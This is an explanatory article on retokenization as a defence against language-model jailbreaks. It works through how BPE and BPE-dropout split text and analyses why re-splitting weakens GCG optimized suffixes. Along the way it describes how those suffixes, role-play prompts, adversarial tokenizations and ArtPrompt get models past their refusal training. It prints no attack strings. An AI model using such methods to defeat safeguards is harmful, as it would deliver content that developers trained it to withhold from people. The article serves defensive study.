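# Retokenization as a defence against jailbreaks, and how it changes the meaning of prompts

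## Tokens, jailbreaks and machine-optimized suffixes

Retokenization is a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The defender usually keeps the wording of a prompt and changes only how software splits it into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes instead of letters. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it against a then-new kind of attack in which an algorithm searches for a string, usually gibberish, that can be added to a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists retokenizing among the ways to modify a user's input before the model receives it, and warns that such methods may be expensive or reduce the model's performance.

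Why anyone would expect this to work depends on how text becomes tokens, a process mechanical enough to follow by hand.

### From characters to tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first become a sequence of numbers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) compares numbering the characters with numbering the words, using the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 characters or seven words. Numbering characters produces very long sequences, while numbering words requires a very large vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. Current practice is to use a vocabulary of common words, common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and all single characters, so that it can spell anything. Each entry has its own index number.

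Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*. BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems, which had trouble with names, compounds and other words too rare to have their own vocabulary entries.

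The learning procedure starts from a body of text with every word split into characters. A program counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it appears, and counts again. Each joining rule is called a merge. The designer chooses how many merges the program makes, and the final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new entry per merge. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges in one setting and 89,500 in another. Modern tokenizers commonly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, but otherwise work the same way.

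The sample program that Sennrich and colleagues printed learns from a tiny text: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (The program also adds an end-of-word marker, which doesn't matter here.) The letters *e* and *s* are adjacent nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", which ties with *s* and *t* for the most frequent pair. The program breaks ties by choosing the pair it counted first, so the first merge joins *e* and *s*. The second joins *es* and *t*, which are also adjacent nine times. The next two join *l* and *o*, then *lo* and *w*, each adjacent seven times.

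To cut up a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which the program learned them. The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy text, but four merges are enough to deal with it:

| Merge | "lowest" after the merge |
|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, s, t |
| 1. e + s | l, o, w, es, t |
| 2. es + t | l, o, w, est |
| 3. l + o | lo, w, est |
| 4. lo + w | low, est |

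No merge in the list joins *low* to *est*, so the procedure ends with two tokens, [low, est]. The procedure involves no randomness, so it always splits this word into the same two tokens.

### One text, many token sequences

The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary. The toy tokenizer never produces *lo* as a token when it splits "lowest", but *lo* still has its own number, and a program that bypasses the tokenizer can pass that number to the model. The first half of the word can therefore be split into tokens in three ways (*low*, *lo* and *w*, or three single letters). The second half can also be split in three ways, so the whole word has nine possible token sequences. The one that the standard tokenizer returns, [low, est], is the canonical tokenization, and the other eight are non-canonical.

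Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) define tokenization formally in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. A tokenization of a text *x* is any sequence of entries from a vocabulary *V* that yields *x* when joined in order. An encoding function τ maps each text to a single canonical sequence, τ(*x*), and every other tokenization of *x* is non-canonical. A decoding function κ turns sequences back into text, and κ(τ(*x*)) = *x* always holds, so encoding loses nothing. However, decoding a sequence and encoding the result may not return the original sequence. For example, [lo, w, est] decodes to "lowest", which encodes to [low, est].

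The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. If each word can be split in nine ways, two words have 81 combinations and ten have about 3.5 billion. A text of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not be cut, so there are at most 2^(*n*−1) splits. The vocabulary rules out many of these (it allows nine of the 32 for "lowest"), but too many remain for anyone to try them all, even for a short prompt.

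*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". The standard tokenizer of Llama, Meta's family of open models, splits the word into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] is also a valid tokenization. Neither split is based on syllables or meaning, and the first is canonical only because of the pair counts in some body of text. Both splits have two tokens, so a non-canonical split is not necessarily finer than the canonical one.

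These are different inputs to the model. It first uses each token's number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that training has attached to that entry. It does not work out the vector for *low* from the vectors for *lo* and *w*, or from the letters. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) reports that most tokenizers have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front of it, and typically for "The", "the" and "THE" as well. Each entry's vector is learned from its own occurrences alone. The paper also reports that cl100k, a vocabulary published by OpenAI, stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each.

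[low, est] and [lo, w, est] share only their last vector, which sits at a different position in each. A model that treats the two alike must have learned to do so, and standard training gives it little direct help because, as Steger and colleagues note, it presents only canonical tokenizations. Geh and colleagues found that models still largely grasp the meaning of text split in ways they were not trained on, but different splits of one prompt can lead to different answers. *Generating output diversity from prompt re-tokenization* exploits this in experiments on knowledge questions, mathematics and programming. Re-splitting made easy problems slightly harder, but it also let models solve some problems that ordinary repeated sampling never got right.

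### Refusals and two ways around them

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of internet text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it on sample answers written by people and reward it for responses that people prefer. Refusal training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, typically with a sentence that starts "I'm sorry, but". The model may still be able to answer those requests, and NIST describes attackers who target this later training to re-enable what it suppressed.

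A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For retokenization, the important difference between jailbreaks is whether they work through particular tokens or through the meaning of the text.

The attack that Jain and colleagues used as their test case, published by Zou and colleagues earlier in 2023, adds an optimized suffix of 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. An algorithm chose those tokens over 500 rounds of search, testing candidates on Vicuna and Guanaco, two freely available chat models with 7 billion parameters each, which is very small by present standards. To a human reader, the suffix is a jumble of word pieces, stray punctuation and code fragments, with no argument or story. The algorithm selected it because that exact sequence of tokens made the models more likely to comply.

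Other jailbreaks rely on the meaning of the prompt, so a paraphrase might work just as well. In a role-play attack, for example, the user asks the model to act as a character who has no rules, or presents the request as fiction. NIST classifies such attacks as manual methods, separately from those that rely on optimization.

Attacks that work through a prompt's meaning are an important part of the jailbreak problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran eleven known attacks against eight open models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that demand an answer in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rates were between 12.0% and 14.9% for attacks that encode the request or perturb its characters or words, and for blunt commands to ignore the rules. The benchmark's designers caution that a model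 that cannot decode an encoded request will look safe only because it failed to understand the request. They also keep the individual attacks secret, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how well optimized suffixes in particular work.

### What an attack success rate measures

Percentages like these are attack success rates, the standard measure in this field:

attack success rate = harmful requests that the model answers under attack ÷ harmful requests tried

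Researchers disagree about what counts as answering a request. Maple and colleagues found three thresholds in the literature: some studies require only that the model not refuse outright, others require a substantive attempt, and others require a response that delivers what was requested. The judges also make errors, since they are usually language models too. Those in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable. A rate is therefore most useful when compared with another from the same study, with the same requests and the same judge.

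The most important figure to compare with an attack's success rate is the rate without any attack, because models answer some harmful requests when simply asked. Across the MLCommons benchmark, this baseline was 11.08%, compared with 18.65% under attack. In 2023 tests by Jain and colleagues, Vicuna answered 79% of harmful requests with the optimized suffix and about 5% without it, so the suffix accounted for nearly all of its compliance. Falcon, another 7-billion-parameter model, answered 70% with the suffix and 78% without. The suffix had been tuned on other models and did not make Falcon more compliant. Breaking a suffix can at best return a model to its own baseline, so a defence that destroyed this one completely would have left Falcon as compliant as before.

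### The bet behind the defence

Jain and colleagues guessed that optimized suffixes "exploit specific adversarial combinations of tokens". If so, splitting the same characters into different tokens should disrupt the attack, because the combination that the search found is no longer there. In their example, the defender might split "studying" into *study* and *ing*. To split whole prompts at random, they used BPE-dropout, which skips some of the tokenizer's merges.

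Ordinary text should be affected less, because its meaning does not depend on one exact sequence of tokens. Jain and colleagues also thought that models could handle broken tokens because training data is full of misspellings and oddly chunked words, which the tokenizer breaks into unusual pieces. They suggested this as the likely explanation for an earlier finding that broken tokens hardly changed what the first LLaMA model wrote.

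The defence thus depends on a new split damaging the attacker's string more than it damages ordinary text. The defender can re-split the whole prompt without knowing which part is the attack, or whether there is one. For the same reason, the defence doesn't help against a role-play jailbreak, which is ordinary text and should survive a re-split about as well as a harmless question.

Retokenization re-splits the plain-language harmful request as well as the optimized suffix attached to it. For the defence to succeed, the model must still recognize the request as harmful and refuse it, but its refusal training used canonical tokenizations. Understanding a re-split request and refusing it are separate abilities, so a model may still understand the request but refuse it less reliably. Geh and colleagues exploited this by leaving the wording of openly harmful requests unchanged and searching for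 token splits that would get the model to answer. Their attack got past the refusals of three models about as well as established jailbreaks do.

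## How a prompt is split again

BPE-dropout, the standard tool for re-splitting a prompt, began as a training aid for translation systems. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced it to correct a side effect of ordinary tokenization. BPE splits a word the same way every time, so common words appear in training only as whole tokens, and the pieces inside them rarely appear alone. Provilkov and colleagues found that the most frequent character sequences in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens appeared mostly inside larger tokens.

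Taku Kudo had proposed a remedy in 2018, called subword regularization. Each time a sentence comes up in training, software draws one of its possible splits at random. Ordinary training maximizes the probability of the right translation for a single split, while Kudo's version maximizes an average over splits:

L = Σ E[log P(*y* | *x*, θ)]

The sum is over pairs of a sentence and its translation, *x* and *y* are random splits of the two, θ is the model's parameters, and E is the average over the draws. In practice, each training step uses a single draw.

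Kudo's method needed a separate tokenizer with its own statistical model, which ruled out BPE. Provilkov and colleagues showed that an ordinary BPE tokenizer can produce many splits of the same word if it skips some merges at random. They usually skipped merges with probability 0.1 during training and never during translation. This improved BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by up to 2.3 points.

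The defence reverses this arrangement, since the model trains on canonical splits and receives random ones in use. Provilkov and colleagues found that models trained at high dropout rates, on text split almost into single letters, could not translate canonically split text at all. Those were small translation models and the mismatch was in the opposite direction, so we cannot predict a chat model's behaviour from this result, but it is a reason to expect some loss of performance.

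### The algorithm, pass by pass

BPE-dropout keeps the tokenizer's vocabulary and its ordered list of merges. It handles each word separately:

1. Split the word into single characters.
2. List every merge that the current pieces allow. If a merge is possible in two places, as *e* + *r* is in "merger", list both.
3. Cross out each listed merge with probability *p*, independently of the others.
4. If any merge is left, apply the one that comes earliest in the tokenizer's own list, then return to step 2.
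5. If none is left, stop and return the current pieces.

A skip therefore lasts for one pass. If another merge was not skipped in that pass, and the skipped merge's two pieces are still there, the algorithm lists the skipped merge again and makes a new random draw for it. If every available merge is skipped in the same pass, the algorithm stops merging the word. With *k* merges on the list, this happens with probability *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.4, the algorithm stops at that pass 40% of the time for a word with one available merge, and less than 3% of the time for a word with four.

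The toy tokenizer from the previous section has four merges, in this order: *e* + *s*, *es* + *t*, *l* + *o*, *lo* + *w*. At *p* = 0 the algorithm skips nothing and returns the canonical split of "lowest", [low, est]. At *p* = 1 it skips everything in the first pass and returns six letters. At *p* = 0.4 the result varies, and one possible run goes as follows:

| Pass | Merges listed | Skipped | Applied | Pieces afterwards |
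|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s, l + o | e + s | l + o | lo, w, e, s, t |
| 2 | e + s, lo + w | none | e + s | lo, w, es, t |
| 3 | es + t, lo + w | both | none | lo, w, es, t |

The algorithm randomly drops the merge of *e* and *s* in the first pass but applies it in the second. The merge of *lo* and *w* is not dropped in the second pass either, but the algorithm applies only one merge per pass, and *e* + *s* comes earlier in the list.

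Skipping a merge can also let a different one take its place. Provilkov and colleagues show three runs on "unrelated", which their standard tokenizer keeps whole, that end in [un, rel, ated], [un, relat, ed] and [u, n, relate, d]. Normally the last *e* joins the *d*, but in the third run the algorithm skipped that merge long enough for the *e* to join *at* instead.

BPE-dropout drops merges, not tokens, so every letter stays and decoding the new sequence returns the original text. The translation experiments were a small exception, because their vocabularies lacked a few of the pieces that skipping merges can leave behind. The software replaced these pieces with a marker for unknown text, which made up about 0.6% of the tokens in one English data set. A tokenizer with an entry for every byte avoids this problem.

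### How likely a token is to survive

The defence is meant to break up an attacker's tokens, so it matters how often a token stays whole. Take the word "low" on its own. The algorithm must merge *l* + *o* and then *lo* + *w*. Each is the only merge available at that step, so a single skip ends the process. The token stays whole with probability (1 − *p*)², or 36% at *p* = 0.4. Similarly, a token that needs *m* merges, with only one available at each step, stays whole with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*.

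Each merge reduces the number of pieces by one, so a token of *n* characters always takes *n* − 1 merges. Long tokens are therefore much more fragile than short ones:

| Token length | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | 81% | 64% | 36% | 4% |
| 5 characters | 66% | 41% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 8 characters | 48% | 21% | 3% | 0.001% |

Being common does not directly protect a word from being split. An everyday eight-letter word that the tokenizer builds in a single chain of merges will split 97% of the time at *p* = 0.4.

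The formula is exact only when its condition holds, as "lowest" shows. Working through every possible run at *p* = 0.4 shows that *low* survives 36% of the time, as the formula predicts, but *est* survives 59.5% of the time, although it also takes two merges. The merges for *est* come earlier in the list. When one of them fails, the algorithm may apply a merge for *low* instead, and the next pass gives the failed merge another draw. The merges for *low* get no second draw, because their draws count only when no merge for *est* survives the pass, and a failure then ends the merging. In real words, merges may also compete for the same letter, as in "unrelated", which can lower a token's chances as well as raise them, so (1 − *p*)^*m* is a rule of thumb for real tokens.

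The second chances also make it risky to reimplement the method from a short description. Jain and colleagues write that they "drop p% of merges from the BPE tokenizer". That could mean removing 40% of the merges from the list once and then tokenizing as usual. Each of the four merges for "lowest" would then have to survive a single draw, so the canonical split would come out 13% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the published algorithm. Removing merges once would also split every "lowest" in the prompt the same way. Jain and colleagues cite Provilkov and colleagues for the procedure, so they probably used repeated draws, but two programs with the same *p* may disrupt a prompt to quite different degrees.

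### Other ways to draw a split

BPE-dropout requires a list of merges, which some tokenizers don't have. WordPiece, the tokenizer of the language model BERT, instead repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the next part of a word. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapts BPE-dropout to this method by randomly removing vocabulary entries during matching, so the tokenizer has to use shorter ones.

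To test how well models read random splits, Zheng and colleagues used a sampling procedure that gives every possible split of a token the same probability. The procedure first computes *W*(*i*), the number of ways to split the token from position *i* onwards. At the end of the token, *W* is 1. Anywhere else, *W*(*i*) is the sum of *W*(*j*) over every later position *j* for which the characters between *i* and *j* form a vocabulary entry. The procedure then works from left to right, and at position *i* it picks the piece that ends at *j* with probability *W*(*j*)/*W*(*i*). The probability of a complete split is the product of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every split has probability 1/*W*(0).

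The sampler gives each of the nine splits of "lowest" a probability of one in nine. It works inside one canonical token at a time. From Llama's [p, enguin], it can break *enguin* further, but it can never return [peng, uin], because *peng* crosses the boundary after the *p*.

StochasTok, a method by Sims and colleagues that Steger and colleagues analyse, also starts from the finished canonical tokens. It picks one token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same text, and repeats this on the new sequence. The number of attempts is the canonical length multiplied by the expansion proportion, α. "Lowest" has two canonical tokens, so α = 1 means two attempts.

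The three methods give very different odds for the same word. These figures follow from working through each algorithm on the toy vocabulary:

| Split of "lowest" | BPE-dropout, p = 0.4 | StochasTok, α = 1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, est | 29.5% | 0% | 11.1% |
| lo, w, est | 15.6% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| low, es, t | 4.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| l, o, w, est | 14.4% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| lo, w, es, t | 4.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
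| low, e, s, t | 2.3% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| l, o, w, es, t | 9.6% | 0% | 11.1% |
| lo, w, e, s, t | 3.8% | 0% | 11.1% |
| l, o, w, e, s, t | 16.0% | 0% | 11.1% |

Steger and colleagues call StochasTok biased because it favours some splits over others with the same number of cuts. In the table, it returns [lo, w, es, t] twice as often as the other splits into four tokens, because it can reach that split in two ways, breaking either *low* or *est* first. It is also biased when some tokens can be divided in more ways than others. If one token can be split into only one pair and its neighbour into any of four, StochasTok picks each token equally often, so the single pair has a probability of one half and each of the four has one eighth. BPE-dropout is also biased, returning [l, o, w, est] about six times as often as [low, e, s, t] only because the merges for *est* come earlier in the list.

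A sampler may also be unable to reach some splits, whatever its settings. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution" in a vocabulary that contains *re*, *vol* and *ution* but neither *revol* nor *volution*. StochasTok cannot produce [re, vol, ution] because it would first have to produce one of the missing tokens. BPE-dropout can reach every split of a word into tokens that the merge list can build, through some series of skips, for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, although the probability may be tiny.

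Steger and colleagues designed two replacements. StochasTok-Uni first draws how many cuts each canonical token will receive, then picks among that token's splits with that many cuts, all equally likely. For "lowest" with two cuts, each of the three possible four-token splits has a probability of one third. StochasTok-Uni can also produce [re, vol, ution], but its tokens still can't cross canonical boundaries. Uniform-K allows tokens to cross them. It draws with equal probability from all splits of the whole input at a set distance from the canonical one, measured by the number of tokens that have to be inserted. Listing all those splits would take exponential time, so the method uses a compact diagram that stores shared stretches only once.

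One method picks at random from every possible split of a text, with equal probability and no limit on the number of cuts. It is simple to define, but the defender can't choose how finely to cut. There are far more fine splits than coarse ones, so the method usually cuts text into small pieces. In a sample that Steger and colleagues print, it cuts "available" into *a*, *v*, *a*, *i*, *l*, *abl* and *e*.

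The defender's choice of sampler affects which of an attacker's tokens are likely to remain whole. The original tests of the defence used BPE-dropout, whereas Zheng and colleagues and Steger and colleagues mainly used other samplers, to study comprehension and training. Results from one group of studies therefore do not automatically apply to the other. The length ratio, which Zheng and colleagues used, provides a common scale for comparison. It is the number of tokens in the new split divided by the number in the canonical split.

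### Changing the tokens or changing the text

All the methods so far use token-level retokenization. They leave the text unchanged and produce a new sequence of token numbers, which the defender must pass directly to the model. This is easy for a company that runs the model itself and for anyone who has downloaded an open one. Jain and colleagues, who worked with open models, describe a token-level method that drops merges inside the tokenizer.

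Someone who can only send text to a model cannot re-split a prompt, because the provider's tokenizer restores the canonical split. The same problem can occur in a company's own software, when one program re-splits the prompt and a later one accepts only text. The prompt looks the same at every stage, so the developers would have to inspect the token numbers to notice the problem.

Text-level retokenization gets around this by changing the text, usually by adding spaces. In most BPE tokenizers, tokens do not continue from one word into the next, so a space forces a cut. The defender might send "lo w est", but the model then receives something different from [lo, w, est], because the second and third tokens will probably be the versions of *w* and *est* that begin with a space, which have their own vocabulary entries. The defender also controls only where the forced cuts fall. The provider's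 tokenizer splits each piece in its usual way, so sending "peng uin" does not guarantee the token *peng*.

By the definitions in the previous section, text-level retokenization produces the canonical tokenization of a different text, not a non-canonical tokenization of the original. A person can often guess that "lo w est" means "lowest", and a model may too, but the original wording is no longer there to check against. In a web address, a password or a line of code, an added space can change the meaning or make the string useless.

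Published evaluations do not always state which form of retokenization they used. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the defence against ArtPrompt, an attack that replaces a sensitive word with a picture of it made from keyboard characters. They describe the defence only briefly, as BPE-dropout with 20% of the merges dropped. Two details suggest that they used text-level retokenization. First, they suggest that the defence sometimes helped the attack because "the spaces introduced by Retokenization" formed a new font for the picture, but BPE-dropout itself adds no spaces. Second, four of the five models they tested were commercial (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini), and outsiders normally reach these by sending text.

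The difference is especially important for this attack because spaces are part of the picture. Adding more spaces changes the picture, while a token-level re-split would have left every character in place. Jiang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about adding spaces to a prompt, and it would be a mistake to treat their results and Jain and colleagues' figures as two measurements of one defence.

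### Which parts change, and why the prompt gets longer

Software builds a chat model's input by combining the user's message with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, and special tokens. Special tokens are single vocabulary entries that mark where each turn begins and ends.

The user's message is the obvious part to re-split, since jailbreaks normally arrive there. In Jain and colleagues' example, the re-split text is the harmful request and the optimized suffix. If an application also gives the model outside material, such as a web page, the defender can re-split that too, because an attacker may have written part of it. The system prompt comes from the developer, so it contains no attack to break up, and an unusual split might make the model misread instructions that support its refusals.

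Special tokens should stay whole. The tokenizer does not build them from letters with merges, and the model has learned in training that one particular token number means "a new turn starts here". If software breaks such a marker into characters, the model receives the letters of its name and no turn boundary. Zheng and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned could no longer answer unusually split questions coherently when no template separated the question from the answer, so the structure around a re-split message seems to matter a good deal.

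Experiments also differ in how much of the text they re-split. In their multiple-choice tests, Steger and colleagues re-split the question but kept the canonical tokenization of the answer options. Re-splitting an entire conversation changes the model's input more, even at the same dropout rate.

Re-splitting usually makes the prompt longer, because the number of tokens in a word equals its number of characters minus the number of merges applied. At *p* = 0.4, "lowest" takes 3.7 tokens on average, compared with two in the canonical split. Provilkov and colleagues found that *p* = 0.1 made sentences in English, French and similar languages about 1.25 times as long. For Chinese and Japanese, they had to raise *p* to 0.6 to get the same increase, so the same dropout rate disrupts some languages more than others.

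The maximum number of tokens a re-split can produce depends on whether the tokenizer starts from characters or bytes. At *p* = 1, the 36-character sentence about grandma's apple pie becomes 36 tokens, compared with about eight in a typical canonical split. If the tokenizer starts from bytes, a single Chinese character, which usually takes three bytes, may become three tokens. The model has to process all these tokens, and they count towards its context window, the most tokens it can take in at once. A long document that fits comfortably in its canonical form may no longer fit after a re-split.

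## Why a new split can disable an optimized suffix

Zou and colleagues' attack uses a search algorithm called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It scores each candidate suffix as an exact sequence of tokens and looks for a sequence that makes a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, typically with words such as "Sure, here is".

### What the search rewards

The opening of the reply matters because a chat model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own first words. Texts that open with an offer to help rarely go on to refuse, so a model that has written "Sure, here is" will probably continue with the answer. The attacker therefore only has to find a suffix that makes the model write those few words.

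Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, write the quantity that GCG tries to reduce as:

loss = −log P(*t* | *r*, *s*)

Here *r* is the harmful request, *s* is the suffix, *t* is the agreeing opening, and P is the probability that the model writes *t* after reading *r* and *s*. The loss is 9.2 when that probability is one in 10,000 and falls to 0.7 when it is one half.

A low loss makes a harmful answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a case that combined a GCG suffix with a safety reminder. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, began its reply with "Sure", but then identified the request as malicious and changed course.

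*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that adding a GCG suffix to one harmful request shifted the model's scores for the possible first tokens of its reply. In a random sample of 1,000 benign and attacked sentences, the attacked ones also had higher entropy, meaning the model spread its probability more evenly over many first tokens. Perhaps an opening that agrees to the request is often only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so that a small change in the input could restore the refusal. Entropy alone doesn't determine the size of that margin, though.

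GCG's loss is computed on a single tokenization of the suffix, the token sequence *s*, whereas Kudo's training formula averages over random splits. GCG therefore ranks two suffixes with the same loss equally, even if one works under every split and the other works only under the split used during optimization.

The search may even favour suffixes that depend on their exact tokens. Suppose that part of a suffix's effect comes from its text, which is the same under every split, and the rest comes from its exact tokens. GCG evaluates thousands of candidates and keeps the best, so part of the winner's score probably comes from tokens that happen to suit the model unusually well. A re-split replaces them with tokens that no search selected. Similarly, the top scorer in one exam usually scores lower in the next, because part of the first result was luck. By this reasoning, a re-split should weaken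 most suffixes, but it should remove a suffix's effect completely only if the text contributed nothing.

### How rarely a whole suffix survives

Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each needing two merges in a single chain, as "low" does. By the survival formula from the previous section, each token stays whole 36% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.4. If the tokens break independently, all 20 stay whole with probability 0.36²⁰, or about 1.3 in a billion.

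| Dropout rate | One token stays whole | Whole tokens out of 20, on average | All 20 stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 16.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 12.8 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 7.2 | 1 in 750 million |
| 0.6 | 16% | 3.2 | 1 in 8 quadrillion |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.8 | less than 1 in 10²⁷ |

Real suffixes mix tokens of different lengths. Retokenization cannot split a single punctuation mark, but it nearly always splits an eight-letter word. If five of the 20 tokens are punctuation marks, ten need two merges and five are eight-letter words, the chance that the whole suffix stays intact at *p* = 0.4 is about one in 1.6 trillion.

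The complete sequence almost never survives re-splitting, but some of its tokens usually do. With two merges per token and *p* = 0.4, between five and nine of the 20 tokens stay whole in about three quarters of re-splits, and ten or more do in 14%. A given pair of neighbouring tokens survives together in only 13% of re-splits, and a given run of three in about 5%.

These odds can be used to test whether a suffix needs every token to be right in order to work. If it did, a dropout rate of 0.2 would already defeat all but one attack in 7,500, and higher rates would bring no further benefit.

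### The founding test

Jain and colleagues tuned their suffix on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, then tested it on both and on Falcon-7B-Instruct. They included Falcon because it has a different vocabulary, which they thought might matter for this defence. They re-split the prompts with BPE-dropout at rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Because BPE-dropout skips merges at random, they reported the average of four runs.

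The defence worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco at a dropout rate of 0.4:

| Model | Attack success, canonical split | Attack success, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 78% |

The attack lost about a third of its successes on Vicuna and a little under half on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues describe the success rate on Falcon as unchanged, which is expected because the suffix had never worked on that model.

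Falcon's vocabulary makes its result harder to interpret. A suffix found with one tokenizer usually becomes a different token sequence in another, so Falcon probably received a new split of the suffix even before Jain and colleagues dropped any merges. That could be why the attack failed on Falcon, but Falcon was also trained differently from the other two models, and results from one model aren't enough to separate the effects of tokenization and training.

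Jain and colleagues show Vicuna's responses, at three dropout rates, to one request for instructions on making and distributing counterfeit money. At a rate of 0, which keeps the canonical split, Vicuna began to give the instructions. At 0.4 it refused. At 0.8 it apologized, wrote that it was not sure what the user was asking, and requested more context.

Both of those last two replies would count as successful defences in the test. Jain and colleagues scored an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". The apology at 0.8 contains one of them, although the model had apparently lost track of the request rather than refused it. The opposite error is also possible, since a muddled reply without any of these phrases would count as a successful attack. They inspected replies by hand and found them coherent, so muddled replies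 are unlikely to account for much of the remaining 52%.

These results are from 2023 and cover one attack on three 7-billion-parameter models. They are still useful for working out what a re-split does to a suffix, because Jain and colleagues tested several dropout rates and also measured how the models behaved without the suffix.

### Why half of the attacks still worked

Half of the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still succeeded at a dropout rate of 0.4, whereas almost none would have if the suffix had worked like a password.

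Some of those successes had nothing to do with the suffix. At the same dropout rate, Vicuna answered 11% of the harmful requests without any suffix, and Guanaco answered 33%. Subtracting these baselines gives the suffix's own contribution:

| Model | Added by the suffix, canonical split | Added by the suffix, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73 points | 41 points |
| Guanaco-7B | 64 points | 19 points |

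The defence therefore removed about 70% of the suffix's effect on Guanaco, more than the raw rates suggest, and a little under half on Vicuna. A large effect still remains to be explained, especially on Vicuna.

The best dropout rate is also evidence against the password account. If the suffix worked like a password, a rate of 0.2 would break it almost every time, and the attack success rate would then be close to the rate for re-split requests with no suffix. But Jain and colleagues got their best results at 0.4. The no-suffix baseline doesn't explain this, since for both models it was higher at 0.4 than with the canonical split. The suffix seems to have kept some of its effect at 0.2 and lost more of it as more tokens broke.

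Another test in the same paper suggests that the remaining effect came from the suffix's text. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the attacked prompts, and most of the paraphrases left out the suffix. Attack success fell to 5% on Vicuna and 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for both models without an attack. Retokenization keeps every character of the suffix, and attack success stayed much higher with it.

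#### Could most of the tokens be unnecessary?

If only a few tokens in a suffix mattered, the suffix would often survive a re-split. With two merges per token and *p* = 0.4, one particular token stays whole 36% of the time, and three particular tokens all stay whole about 5% of the time.

Mu and colleagues looked for unnecessary tokens in GCG suffixes. They gave each position a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights during the search, with a penalty that pushed them towards 0. They then removed the tokens with low weights, but undid any removal that raised the loss. They tested this with 50 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

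They found little to remove. Suffixes of 20 tokens lost 4.1% of their length on average, less than one token each. On Vicuna, the figure was 1.4%, or about one token for every three or four suffixes. The average attack success rate was 77% both before and after. Suffixes of 30 tokens lost 7.5%, possibly in part because Mu and colleagues had padded them with exclamation marks. The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18.

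Redundancy on this scale barely changes a suffix's odds of surviving. Even if it needed only 18 exact tokens, it would survive a re-split at *p* = 0.4 about once in 100 million times.

However, Mu and colleagues kept a token in the suffix if removing it raised the loss, even if the attack would still have worked without it. If removing a token reduced the probability of the agreeing opening from 95% to 90%, for example, the token would stay, though the attack hardly needs it. The experiment therefore shows that most tokens contribute, but not that the attack fails when one is missing. With only 50 requests, it could also miss moderate drops in the success rate. On the larger Llama 2 model, success fell from 74% to 66% after the removals, which was within the margin of error.

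#### Spare strength and readable pieces

A suffix might survive a re-split because it can lose several tokens and still work. If any eight whole tokens out of 20 were enough, a re-split at *p* = 0.4 would leave enough of them 44% of the time. If the suffix needed ten, the figure would be 14%. But it is doubtful that a suffix could lose 12 tokens outright and keep working, because Mu and colleagues could seldom remove even one on Vicuna without raising the loss.

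Breaking a token, unlike removing it, leaves all its letters in the prompt. As described earlier, models can largely understand text in unusual splits, so a model may read the pieces of a broken token much as it would read the whole. Part of the suffix's effect could then survive even when very few of its tokens remain intact.

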